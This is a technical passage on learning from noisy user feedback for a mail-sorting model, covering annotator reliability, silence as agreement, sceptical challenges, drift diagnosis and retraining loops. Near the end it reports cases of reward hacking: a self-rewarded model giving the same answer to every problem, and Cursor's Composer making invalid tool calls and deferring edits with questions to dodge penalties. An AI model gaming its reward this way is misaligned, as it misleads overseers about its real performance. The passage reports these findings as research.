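Another approach is to test each person on messages whose folder is already known. In *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Younesian, Hong and colleagues (2020) recommend estimating annotators' tables with a small trusted set and updating the estimates as new batches of labels arrive. Their updating method cut the error rate of the combined labels by more than 30% on image data. But small sets give rough estimates. If a clerk labels 50 known messages and gets 90% right, her true rate could easily be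 anywhere from about 80% to 96%, and separate estimates for each of five folders would be even rougher. The office would also have to keep these messages out of its audit set, because the tables affect what the sorter trains on.

The method can also go wrong at the first step. If most staff share a misunderstanding, the majority vote will reproduce it, and the correct labels from the one person who knows the rule will appear as errors in their table. Later rounds may never correct this. Simpler schemes that give each person a reputation carry the same risk. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes one for mail, in which each user's trust score depends on their past spam reports. Such a score gives some protection against malicious reports. In the office, it should be based on messages whose correct label is already known, not on agreement with colleagues.

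### When silence counts as a label

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that users give their labels independently, but on most correction screens they don't, because they see the model's answer first and act only to object. The system may then record users who do nothing as agreeing.

A sorter might wrongly put a complaint in Invoices, where five members of staff see it. Each ignores 70% of errors because they are busy. The chance that at least one of them corrects this message is 83%, but the chance that three or more do is only 16%. If silence counts as a vote for Invoices, a majority vote will usually keep the wrong label. With one reader, the chance of a correction was 30%, so adding four readers has made the recorded label less likely to be right.

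The tables then compound the error. The silent users always seem to agree with one another and with the sorter, so their tables make them look accurate. The one clerk who corrected the message disagrees with everybody, so her table makes her look careless. The method can therefore end up discounting corrections from the only people who supply any information.

The harm is easier to count when each message has only one reader. Suppose staff move 30 of the messages in the sorter's 100 daily errors, but put 3 of them in another wrong folder. Assume for now that they never move a message that was already in the right folder. If leaving a message alone counts as agreement, the new training data contain 900 labels that were right from the start and 27 that staff corrected. The labels are then 92.7% correct, little better than the sorter's own 90%. Of the 73 wrong labels, 70 are mistakes that staff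 left alone.

What a silence is worth depends on who was silent. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a message is wrong, given that its reader did nothing:

*wrong and ignored ÷ (wrong and ignored + right)*

For a reader who ignores 70% of errors, this is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.90), or 7.2%. The table compares three readers who each receive 1,000 messages.

| Reader | Messages left alone | Wrong among them | Chance that a silent message is wrong |
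|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the mail | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Ignores 70% of errors | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |
| Ignores 10% of errors | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |

When a reader makes no correction, that is good evidence that the sorter was right if the reader is careful, but very weak evidence if the reader is busy. If nobody opened the message, the lack of a correction is no evidence at all. The office should therefore at least record whether someone opened each message, which is easier with mail than with the feed that Pustet and colleagues designed.

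Ignoring silence and training only on corrections would leave 30 examples a day, all of them messages that the sorter got wrong. A model trained on nothing else could forget how to file the easy mail. A compromise is to keep every correction but count silence only when it comes from careful readers. Suppose half the mail goes to careful readers, who ignore 10% of errors, and half to busy readers, who ignore 70%, and a tenth of all corrections are wrong. Using every message gives 1,000 labels, of which 4.6% are wrong. Dropping the messages that busy readers didn't correct leaves 515 labels, of which 2.1% are wrong.

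The smaller set is probably better if both halves of the users handle the same kinds of mail. If the careful half deals only with invoices and orders, dropping the messages the other half left uncorrected removes most of the ordinary complaints and job applications from the training data. In that case it would be better to keep those messages and give them less weight.

### Estimating who is too busy to respond

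The office doesn't know in advance who ignores 70% of errors. Lockhart and colleagues designed SURF (Selective Use of useR Feedback) to estimate this from the feedback itself. SURF keeps Dawid and Skene's tables, treats the classifier as one more fallible user, and adds a "busyness" *ε* for each person, which is the probability that the person leaves the classifier's label in place regardless of what the label is.

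For each item, let *p* be the current estimate of the probability that the classifier was right. The likelihood of what the user did is then

- *ε + (1 − ε)p* if the recorded label matches the classifier's, because the user was either busy or attentive and in agreement
- *(1 − ε)(1 − p)* if the user changed the label, because they must have been attentive and have disagreed.

SURF multiplies these likelihoods over all the items the person received and picks the value of *ε* that makes the product largest. In the office example, if *p* is 0.9 for every message, the chance of a correction is (1 − *ε*) × 0.1. Staff corrected 30 messages in 1,000, or 3%, so the best estimate of *ε* is 0.7, which matches the 70% of errors they ignored.

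In practice *p* varies from message to message, and this variation provides most of the information. If a clerk who is busy 70% of the time does not move a message that is 99% likely to be in the right folder, the chance that she was busy remains about 70%. If the message is only 20% likely to be in the right folder, that chance rises to 92%. Somebody who repeatedly leaves doubtful messages where they are is probably not reading them.

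To account for silence, SURF then replaces the table entry *π* with *ε + (1 − ε)π* wherever the user's label matches the classifier's. For a very busy user, the new entry is close to 1 whichever folder is right, so her silence hardly affects the result. SURF updates the tables, the true labels and the busyness estimates in turn until they settle.

Lockhart and colleagues tested this in simulation, with 1,000 images of handwritten digits in each run. A simulated classifier labelled every image, and then 5, 10 or all 15 of the simulated users saw each one. The researchers varied how often the classifier and the users were wrong, and how often the users were busy. The table gives the share of true labels that each method recovered in four of the settings.

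| Classifier wrong | Users wrong | Users busy | Users per image | SURF | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 30% | 5 | 98.5% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 5 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 15 | 57.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 40% | 15 | 89.6% | 76.6% |

SURF's advantage is large when users are often busy and the classifier is often wrong. It does badly when users are much less accurate than the classifier and always respond. It recovered 57.6% of the labels there, whereas keeping the classifier's answers would have recovered 75%. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that SURF estimated busyness poorly. A plausible cause is that its likelihood assumes an attentive user agrees with the classifier exactly when the classifier is right. That is roughly true of an accurate user, but far from true of one who is wrong three times out of four.

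Few offices employ such people, so the bad case may matter less than what the simulation left out. The digits served only as ten possible labels, because neither the simulated classifier nor SURF used the images. Nobody retrained a classifier on the recovered labels to see whether it improved. Within each run, all the users had the same error rate and were equally busy, so the experiment doesn't show how well SURF can tell a careful clerk from a busy one, which is what the office would want it to do.

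The simulated users were also busy at random, whereas real users' silence has a pattern. The accounts clerk may correct every invoice and never touch a job application, so a single figure for her busyness would be too high for invoices and too low for applications. SURF also had at least five users for each image, but most of the office's messages have one reader. With so little overlap, a cruder estimate may work just as well. The office can compare corrections with audited errors, as it would to check for fatigue, but separately for each person and folder. It can then count silence as agreement only where the person corrects most errors.

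### Questioning a user's label

Dawid and Skene's method and SURF both work on labels after people have given them. Under sceptical learning, the system goes back to the user and asks again. Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, introduced the idea for systems that continually ask non-experts for feedback, where a significant fraction of the labels can be wrong. Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Skeptical Learning*, give the full algorithm, which they used to recognise students' locations and means of transport from phone sensors:

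1. At first the system asks for every label and believes the answers. It keeps a running score of how accurate its own predictions have been for each label.
2. Once it is confident enough, it starts to compare each answer with its prediction. A built-in hierarchy of concepts prevents false alarms. If the user says "vehicle" and the model's prediction is "bus", the two are compatible.
3. If the two conflict, the system multiplies the model's score for its prediction by its recent accuracy on that label. It asks the user to reconsider if the result is higher than its confidence in the user multiplied by a fixed threshold.
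4. It accepts the second answer as final, on the assumption that the user is trying to help.
5. Later it stops asking for every label and asks only when its own confidence is low.

Suppose the sorter puts a message in Invoices with a score of 0.9 and has been right on 95% of recent invoices, so its confidence is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The clerk moves the message to Complaints. With a threshold of 0.9, a clerk whose past labels for Complaints were 80% right gets a second question, because 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72, which is below the sorter's confidence. A clerk whose labels were 98% right does not, because 0.9 × 0.98 is 0.882, which is above it.

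All this depends on the model estimating its own accuracy realistically. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, showed how the original version fails. It used random forests, which combine many decision trees and can assign very high confidence to predictions on inputs unlike any in their training data. Such a model may therefore never request a label for a new kind of case. It may also keep challenging users' labels, however often those users have been right.

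Their redesign uses Gaussian processes, a type of model whose uncertainty grows as an input gets further from the training examples. When the user disagrees with a prediction, the system subtracts the model's score for the user's label from its score for the prediction, then divides the difference by the uncertainty. The larger the result, the more likely the system is to challenge the user. A difference of 0.6 leads to a challenge 98% of the time if the uncertainty is 0.3, and 69% of the time if it is 1.2. Because the prediction always has the higher score, the chance of a challenge by this formula never falls below 50%, even when the uncertainty is very high.

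Bontempelli and colleagues compared the two versions on artificial data with a simulated user who gave wrong labels 10% or 40% of the time. The original did slightly better when errors were few and examples came in random order, but it failed in the other conditions, including those where new categories appeared one after another. On two weeks of phone data from 72 people, the new version kept improving for about 200 rounds, while the original levelled off after about 70. The new version needed only about 15 challenges.

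These tests left out the main danger, which is that users may abandon correct labels when the system challenges them. The simulated user always stood by a correct label, so a challenge could only help, and the version that challenged every disagreement predicted best. Real people often give way. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators moved towards suggestions that merely appeared on the screen, and a message questioning someone's answer puts more pressure on them than that.

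In the office example, staff make 30 corrections a day, of which 27 are right and 3 are wrong. Suppose the sorter challenges them all and staff fix the 3 wrong ones. The challenges still make the labels worse overall if staff also back down on more than 3 of the 27 right ones, or 11%. That threshold rises to 44% if staff also move 1% of the 900 correctly filed messages to a wrong folder, because 12 of their 39 corrections are then wrong and challenges can fix more mistakes.

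If the sorter challenges corrections only where its confidence in its own label is highest, a larger share of the challenges should catch slips. But a sorter that puts refund requests in Invoices with high confidence will also challenge the clerk each time she applies the house rule and moves one out. If she gives in, the error will stay in the training data. One safeguard is to stop challenging a kind of correction once several people have independently confirmed it.

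The timing of the second question matters too. In *Help the machine to help you*, Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) tested sceptical learning with students at Trento for four weeks, using the same phone app as Bison and colleagues. In the first week the app asked for the student's location every half-hour and accepted every answer. In the second and third weeks it also challenged suspicious answers, and in the fourth it only asked students to pick out wrong predictions from a list. It sent each day's challenges together at seven in the evening to avoid constant interruptions.

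Students then had to remember where they had been hours earlier and answer a batch of similar questions. Bison and colleagues' results suggest that both make mistakes more likely. The challenge also named the predicted location and asked whether it was correct, which made agreeing the easy answer. The study describes reduced effort and better data as potential benefits, but reports that they were hard to balance. In the office, challenges, like other questions, should come while the message is still open.

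A second person can also settle disagreements between the sorter and the clerk. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a system in which several language models label the same data and an expert checks any label they confidently disagree with. A second person who sees neither the sorter's choice of folder nor the clerk's can't defer to either. Checking a handful of disputed messages a day would take a colleague a minute or two. Another option is to leave labels that a model confidently disagrees with out of training. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* gives this some support, since it found that a classifier's confident disagreements tend to pick out messages that people are likely to mislabel.

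## Finding out what has changed

On a normal day, staff correct 30 of the office sorter's 100 errors. Suppose corrections rise to 45 a day and stay there. At least four different changes would produce this rise, and they need different remedies, so the sorter may not have got worse or need retraining.

### Four changes that look alike

The incoming data may have changed. Suppose a new supplier starts sending 50 invoices a day in a layout the sorter doesn't recognise, and they all land in Other. Errors rise from 100 a day to 150, and staff still correct 30% of them, so corrections rise from 30 a day to 45. The office should label some of the new invoices and retrain the sorter. It should also keep the old training examples, which are still right. Replacing them with newer mail would leave the sorter with fewer examples to learn from for the other 950 messages.

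Users may have changed what they mean by a category. Suppose the manager decides that refund requests, which also number 50 a day, now belong in Complaints instead of Invoices. The mail and the sorter have not changed, but 50 filings a day that were right last week are now wrong, so staff again correct 30% of 150 errors. The old labels are now wrong too, so somebody has to write down the new rule, find the old refund requests in the training data, and relabel or remove them. If the office only adds new examples, the training data will contain refund requests under both Invoices and Complaints.

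Users may have become less reliable. In a rushed fortnight, staff might correct the usual 30 errors a day but also move 15 correctly filed messages into the wrong folders. The log would then contain 45 corrections a day, a third of them mistakes, and retraining would teach the sorter those mistakes. It is better to ask staff for fewer labels until the rush is over, or to give their labels less weight. But giving them less weight does harm if the real change was the refund rule. The clerk who adopted the rule first would look careless, and the office would discount the labels it most needs.

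Lastly, the response rate may have changed. If a reminder from the manager leads staff to correct 45% of errors instead of 30%, they will make 45 corrections with the same mail and the same sorter. Nothing needs repair, and the extra corrections are useful. If the response rate falls instead, the remedy is to make corrections easier or to ask less often and at better moments, because retraining won't bring back the missing answers.

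### How a failing sorter can seem to improve

If staff never move a correctly filed message, then

*observed correction rate = error rate × response rate*

where the response rate is the share of errors that staff correct. With 10% errors and a 30% response rate, staff correct 3% of all messages, or 30 a day. Suppose that between January and June the error rate doubles to 20% while the response rate falls to 10%. Staff then correct 2% of messages, or 20 a day. Anyone watching the log would see corrections fall by a third and conclude that the sorter was improving. In fact, the number of messages left in the wrong folder has risen from 70 a day to 180.

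The two changes could easily come together, but the log is equally consistent with better news:

| Error rate | Response rate | Corrections per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (January) | 30% | 30 |
| 20% | 10% | 20 |
| 10% | 20% | 20 |
| 6.7% | 30% | 20 |

The number of corrections can't tell the last three rows apart, but an audit set can. Suppose someone carefully labels 100 random messages in January and another 100 in June, and finds 10 errors in the first sample and 20 in the second. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* messages is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), so

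- for January, √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03
- for June, √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 0.04
- for the difference between them, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

The difference of 0.10 is therefore two standard errors, just past the conventional threshold of 1.96. But because samples vary, two audits of 100 messages will produce a significant difference only about half the time if the true rates are 10% and 20%. With 200 messages at each date, the expected difference is 2.8 standard errors and the chance of detecting it is about 80%. At 15 seconds a message, an audit of 200 takes 50 minutes.

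Dividing the correction rate by the error rate from the audit gives the response rate. The estimates from 100 messages are rough. Allowing for sampling error, the response rate was between 17% and 54% in January and between 7% and 15% in June. The ranges don't overlap, so the office can be fairly confident that staff are correcting a smaller share of the errors.

### When users change what they mean

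The manager announced the refund rule, so somebody knows about that change. People's ideas of a category can also shift without any announcement, because they see more examples. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution and report five experiments on it, including a controlled lab study.

Amershi (2016), who co-wrote the paper, gives some of its numbers in a later talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. The pages were identical, so a change in the incoming data can't explain the differences between their two sets of labels.

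Carelessness could explain the changed labels, but the researchers also used a test of symmetry, which checks whether the changes run mostly in one direction. At 81.7% consistency, about 37 of the 200 pages changed label. If the choice is yes or no and the changes are random slips, about as many pages should go from yes to no as from no to yes. A split of 25 to 12 would be statistically significant. Six of the nine experts showed a significant change, which suggests that most of them had moved the boundary of the category. Nine people is a small group, but they knew how inconsistent labels affect a model, and there is little reason to expect office staff to be more consistent.

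Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labelling as a remedy. An ordinary labelling tool offers fixed categories, such as "cat" and "not cat". Structured labelling lets people create and tag groups within each category. In Amershi's example, someone deciding which pages are about cats might set aside groups for cat posters, blogs and lions. If she later decides that lions don't count, she can move the whole group at once. She can also split or merge groups. An assisted version recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items.

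People who had these tools revised their labels significantly more often and labelled more consistently, and they preferred structured labelling to the traditional kind. But a person can apply a bad definition consistently, so their labels were not necessarily more accurate. The method also suits someone who has set aside time to label, and a clerk answering mail is unlikely to build groups. The manager could instead tag the borderline kinds of message in the training data. If the old refund requests had a tag, the office could apply the new rule to all of them in one action.

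Without tags, changing a definition can mean a lot of relabelling. *ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) describes a Microsoft system for training classifiers to find rare things, such as book reviews on the web. If one page in 10,000 is a book review, finding 1,000 in a random sample means labelling ten million pages. Designers therefore choose the sample by other means and label it in large batches. If the resulting model keeps picking out magazine reviews and the designer decides that those should count after all, the new definition might invalidate much of the labelled data.

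Simard and colleagues use this unmeasured illustration to argue for short cycles in which one person labels, trains and checks, and can edit her earlier labels when her idea of the category changes. An office with 20 labellers can't rely on that, because no one person remembers why each message was labelled as it was.

Suppose the refund rule arrives after 120 working days, when the training data contain 6,000 refund requests under Invoices. If nobody changes those labels and every new refund request is labelled correctly, the new labels will equal the old ones in number after another 120 working days. If staff correct only 30% of the new requests, or 15 a day, this will take 400 working days. If the system also treats uncorrected labels as correct, it will add the other 35 requests to Invoices each day, and the new labels will never equal the old ones in number.

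The office could also make the opposite mistake and treat a disagreement about what a label means as bad work. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that complete labelling guidelines are often impractical to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that workers fill the gaps with their own interpretations. Screening workers or looking for poor work doesn't solve this problem and can lead an employer to reject honest work.

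### When people become less reliable

A fall in someone's accuracy is easy to confuse with a run of harder cases. *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes* (2018) describes a survey in which experts assigned terms to very general categories. The experts agreed less towards the end, but they all answered the questions in the same order, and the last six concerned concepts of space and time that may simply be difficult. According to the paper, fatigue, difficulty or both could be responsible. Giving each expert the questions in a different random order would have helped to separate the two effects.

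Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, had a better way to rule out harder cases, because about 51 people had labelled each picture. They analysed existing records from 2,571 crowdworkers, each of whom had sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average. Mou and colleagues split each session into halves of 100 pictures and found 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the drop wasn't caused by harder pictures.

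Large drops in accuracy within a session were rare in this easy task, affecting 18 of 2,571 workers (0.7%), but they were more common than chance would explain. If every worker had been steadily right 95% of the time, random variation would have produced one or two such drops. Less accurate workers vary more, so a few more of the 18 drops may also be due to chance.

Nine of the 18 had passed the data set's attention checks, ten items scattered through the session to catch people who weren't looking. One of the nine got nine of the ten checks right, even though their accuracy fell to about 15% around the middle of the session before recovering. With one check for every 20 pictures, a lapse of about 20 pictures usually includes only one check. A single score for a whole session can therefore miss a stretch of nearly worthless labels.

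Mou and colleagues then built a system that accounts for such changes in a person's reliability. It uses learning to defer, in which a model either answers a case itself or hands it to a person. The ideal rule is to hand over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Most earlier systems assume that the person's reliability is constant. If the sorter is 85% sure of a folder, and the clerk is right 95% of the time in the morning but 80% late in the afternoon, the system should ask her in the morning and use the sorter's choice late in the afternoon. If she never fell below 85%, tracking her reliability would not change the decision.

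The system has two versions. One learns a separate rule for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases and also receives the result of the person's most recent checked answer. The researchers trained both on simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of three of the 18 real workers. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that the model and the person together got right with the recurrent version.

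| Worker's pattern | Reliability assumed constant | Reliability tracked | Tracked without checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Improvement, then a partial decline | 93.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

When the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), but 200 answers were too few to establish the smallest gain.

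The last column of the table, which matters most for an office, shows that most of the gain remains without checking the person's answers. This is because the system had learned that person's curve during training and the same curve applied in the test. An office would seldom know in advance that a clerk becomes careless after her 120th message. Checked answers helped more when the simulated person departed from the usual pattern, but even then they added at most 0.58 points in the reported test of a temporary drop. The three workers came from the 0.7% with the largest declines, so the gains for ordinary workers would probably be much smaller.

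Two further tests used simulated people. In one, a simulated radiologist read chest X-rays over a working week. The daily pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, but Mou and colleagues exaggerated the swings because realistic ones were too small to change the decisions. Tracking reliability raised the average score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to 0.836 for one pattern and from 0.774 to 0.806 for another. In the other test, which used abusive tweets and three invented patterns, accuracy rose by about 0.9 to 1.4 points. These results show that the method can follow a large change in reliability, but not how often such changes occur at work.

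Two of the paper's warnings apply to the office. If the system stops asking a clerk because she has been doing badly, it will not detect when she recovers, so it should still ask her occasionally. A record of when each person makes mistakes could also be used to monitor staff, so the office should use it only to decide whom to ask.

Comparing colleagues with one another is less intrusive but gives less information. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a team of analysts who all labelled the same 20 emails in each round. They disagreed more as the study went on, which probably made their labels worse and harmed the model trained on them. The paper suggests two contributing causes, that the analysts never discussed their decisions and that some may have lost more motivation than others. The first would have made their ideas of the categories diverge, and the second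 would have made them less reliable. The paper recommends training sessions to reach consensus, which would address the first cause, and selecting the best performers, which would address the second. The agreement figures alone can't show which remedy the team needed.

### Asking users which change has occurred

Asking the user is sometimes the quickest way to find out what has changed. *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that does this for categories arranged in a hierarchy. In the paper's example, Ann's phone assistant recognises the people around her and classifies Dave under Boss. Ann is then promoted, and Dave becomes her subordinate. The assistant might need many examples to detect this change from its sensor data, and might draw the wrong conclusion, but Ann can tell it immediately.

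The system works in three steps:

1. For each category, it compares a set of recent examples with a set of older ones. If they differ by more than a threshold, it assumes that something has changed.
2. It shows the user the hierarchy with the affected categories highlighted, sometimes with a few examples. The user removes wrong highlights and corrects the links between categories.
3. It updates the training data to fit the answer. If a category's own examples have changed, it forgets the old ones. If the user has deleted a category, it deletes the examples. If a category has moved, it transfers the examples to the new parent.

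The comparison in the first step uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

*average similarity of two old examples + average similarity of two recent examples − 2 × average similarity of an old and a recent example*

If old and recent mail are alike, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If pairs of old messages have an average similarity of 0.7, pairs of recent messages also 0.7, and pairs of one old and one recent message 0.6, the result is 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.2. In this system, two examples count as similar only if they have the same label and similar contents. Invoices in a new layout and refund requests with new labels can therefore both raise the measure, so the system needs the user to say which has happened.

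Bontempelli and colleagues tested the system on artificial objects, handwritten characters and newsgroup posts. It asked an average of 1.54 questions per run and usually did substantially better than versions that asked none. In a test with four successive changes, it raised the F1 score by up to 10% on the artificial objects and 5% on the characters. In some runs with the characters, the system didn't notice the change in time to ask about it, so it gained nothing. A more sensitive detector reported three or four times as many changes, but Bontempelli and colleagues rejected it, partly because so many questions would make the user lose interest.

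In these simulations, the user always gave the right answer and every example came with its label, so the experiments did not cover missing or careless feedback. In an office, a clerk who began to mislabel invoices could trigger the same alarm as a real change in the mail. If asked what had changed in the Invoices category, she might not realise that her own hasty labelling was the cause.

### Four tests, in order

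Suppose the office's June audit finds 20 errors in 100 messages, up from 10 in January, while corrections have fallen from 30 to 20 a day. Four tests can narrow down the cause, and each is easier to interpret once the earlier ones are done.

The audit set comes first because it shows whether the sorter is making more errors. Together with the log, it also shows whether staff are correcting a smaller share of them. Reading the errors also helps. Of the 20 errors here, ten are scattered, as in January, five are invoices from the new supplier that the sorter put in Other, and five are refund requests it put in Invoices. But the audit depends on how the auditor understands the categories. An auditor who hadn't heard of the refund rule would miss the five refund requests and count only 15 errors.

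Next, the office runs the June sorter on the January audit messages and compares the results with the January labels. If the sorter still makes ten errors, it handles the old kinds of mail as well as before, so the cause lies in the new mail or the new labels. If it makes more, retraining may have made it worse. Then someone relabels the January messages without seeing the old labels. Since the mail is the same, any differences come from the labelling. Changes with no pattern suggest carelessness or unclear boundaries between folders, while five refund requests that all move from Invoices to Complaints suggest a new rule. But five random changes between two folders would all go the same way one time in 16, so it would be worth showing 20 old refund requests to several people. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether staff are following a decision or sharing a misunderstanding.

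To measure each clerk's reliability, the manager decides the right folder for some messages under the current rules, and the system mixes these into the ordinary questions at random times, so that no clerk gets only easy ones or only ones asked late in the afternoon. A handful of answers gives only a rough estimate, so the office has to combine each clerk's results over several months. It should also check which messages she gets wrong. If they are all refund requests, she probably hasn't heard about the rule, though if the manager chose the answers before the rule took effect, she may be the one who is up to date. Clerks who don't answer get no score, so this test can't show whether they are careful.

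The last test is to ask the people involved a specific question, such as "Do refund requests now go in Complaints, and since when?" Only the manager can confirm that the change was deliberate, and the date shows which old labels need correcting. Asking takes a minute and could come earlier, but a general "Has anything changed?" is hard to answer, and the other tests identify what to ask about. People can report a new rule or a new supplier more reliably than their own lapses or the sorter's accuracy, which Honeycutt and colleagues' participants misjudged even when it was constant.

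The table shows what the office should expect if only one change occurred and the sorter hadn't yet retrained on the new feedback.

| Change | Audit set | Old messages, labelled again | Items with known answers | Question to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of mail | More errors, mostly in the new mail | Same labels | Same scores | They may have noticed the new mail |
| New meaning | More errors, if the auditor knows the new rule | Labels move in one direction | Errors where a person and the answers follow different rules | The manager can confirm the rule and its date |
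| Lower reliability | Same error rate | Scattered changes | Lower scores | They may not know |
| Lower response rate | Same error rate, but staff correct fewer of the errors | Same labels | Fewer answers, same scores | They can say why they stopped |

In practice, changes overlap, as they do here. The June errors come from both the new supplier and the refund rule, and the response rate has fallen as well. The office therefore needs to label some of the supplier's invoices, move the old refund requests to Complaints, and find out why staff now correct a smaller share of mistakes. If the office retrained the sorter on the June corrections alone, the sorter would learn from only 20 of the 200 messages it now misfiles each day.

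## Retraining without making the model worse

Once the office knows why errors have risen, it can retrain the sorter on suitable examples. But retraining can damage a sorter that worked well, and the damaged version then helps produce the training data for the next version.

### One update cycle

A careful update has six steps:

1. Collect the feedback given since the last update, and record which version of the sorter each piece refers to.
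2. Filter out feedback that is probably wrong, or give it less weight, for instance according to each person's reliability.
3. Mix the rest with older examples, after relabelling any that a new rule has made wrong.
4. Train a candidate version on the mixture.
5. Test the candidate and the current version on the same held-out messages, which neither has trained on.
6. Release the candidate if it passes, and keep the old version in case problems appear later. If it fails, carry on with the old version.

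Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains and tests its coding model, Composer, about every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, and releases the new version only if tests show no significant decline in performance. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

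Cursor has billions of words of interaction to learn from in each cycle. The office gets 30 corrections a day, of which about 3 are wrong, so a nightly update would depend heavily on a few people's mistakes. A monthly update would have about 600 corrections, enough to check for patterns before training.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose the sorter tends to put too many complaints in Invoices, and its first version, trained on correct labels, misfiles 1% of all mail as a result. If the office then uses the sorter's output as labels, the next training set already contains that 1%, and the next version adds another 1%.

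Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far this can go. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k*. If training never adds more than *δ* to the bias already in the data, the model's total bias never exceeds

*δ × (m + k) ÷ m*

The formula is easiest to derive when each version trains only on the latest round. Once the bias has settled at *B*, only the model's share of the labels has this bias, so the training data have a bias of *B × k ÷ (m + k)*. Training adds *δ*, which brings the total back to *B*. Solving *B = B × k ÷ (m + k) + δ* for *B* gives the formula above.

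The table applies this to the office, with 1,000 new messages in each round and *δ* at 1% of all mail.

| Messages people label in each round | Bias after 1 retraining | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 11.0% | None |
| 100 | 1.9% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 4.6% | 5% |

Keeping older, correctly labelled messages in the training set slows the growth. The calculation assumes that the mail doesn't change and that people's labels are right and independent of the model. Corrections only partly meet the assumption about labels, because staff see the sorter's choice first.

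A bias can start even when the model makes the best possible guess each time. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, each picture in a set could show either a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds of them show nurses. A classifier that always picks the more likely label will call everyone a nurse, and the next training set will contain hardly any doctors. In one of their experiments, retraining on the growing data made an image classifier both more accurate and more biased, so the update would have passed a test of overall accuracy.

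Language models that grade their own work can fail more abruptly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem, then rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two of three problem collections, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On the third, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model's reward jumped. The model had begun to give almost the same final answer to every problem, so its answers matched each other whether or not they were correct. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop training.

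Training can make a model worse even when the results are checked automatically. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes another 7-billion-parameter model, trained on programming problems with an automatic grader. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps but had fallen close to zero by step 200. The office therefore needs to test each candidate even if it trusts every label.

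Filtering can also cause problems. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer was normally penalized for failing a task, but not if the task included an invalid call, so training made these calls more common on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as failures. Composer also began to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team changed the reward after monitoring showed that the editing rate was falling.

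### Retraining every night for up to a year

Kongsilp studied compounding over much longer periods, in 127 runs that lasted from 14 days to a year. Most used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, as an assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day went as follows:

1. The model worked through 30 shopping requests by searching, browsing and buying.
2. A simulated user reacted to each attempt.
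3. A judge decided which attempts the model should learn from.
4. Overnight, training adjusted a small add-on to the model, known as an adapter, using the accepted attempts and other recent ones. The original model stayed fixed.
5. In the morning, the new version took an exam of 50 other requests, with a score from 0 to 100 for how well its purchases matched them.

The first experiment compared four judges with no training, using five 14-day runs for each. The model scored about 13 before training.

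| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Mean score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user chose to give, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model, with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

For a week, self-judging looked almost as good as knowing the true outcome. On day 7, runs in which the model judged alone averaged 55, and runs in which it also had the user's words averaged 45. By day 14, the scores of all these runs had fallen. One of the self-judged runs crashed early, and the remaining four were too few to show that their day-14 score of 27 was reliably better than no training.

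Only praise counted as acceptance under the stated verdict, so each run yielded zero to seven examples, none of them failures. Three of the five runs reached 54 to 61, and the other two stayed at 14 to 19. Part of the true outcome's advantage may come from a difference in training, because the model also retried rejected attempts and trained on the results under the other judges.

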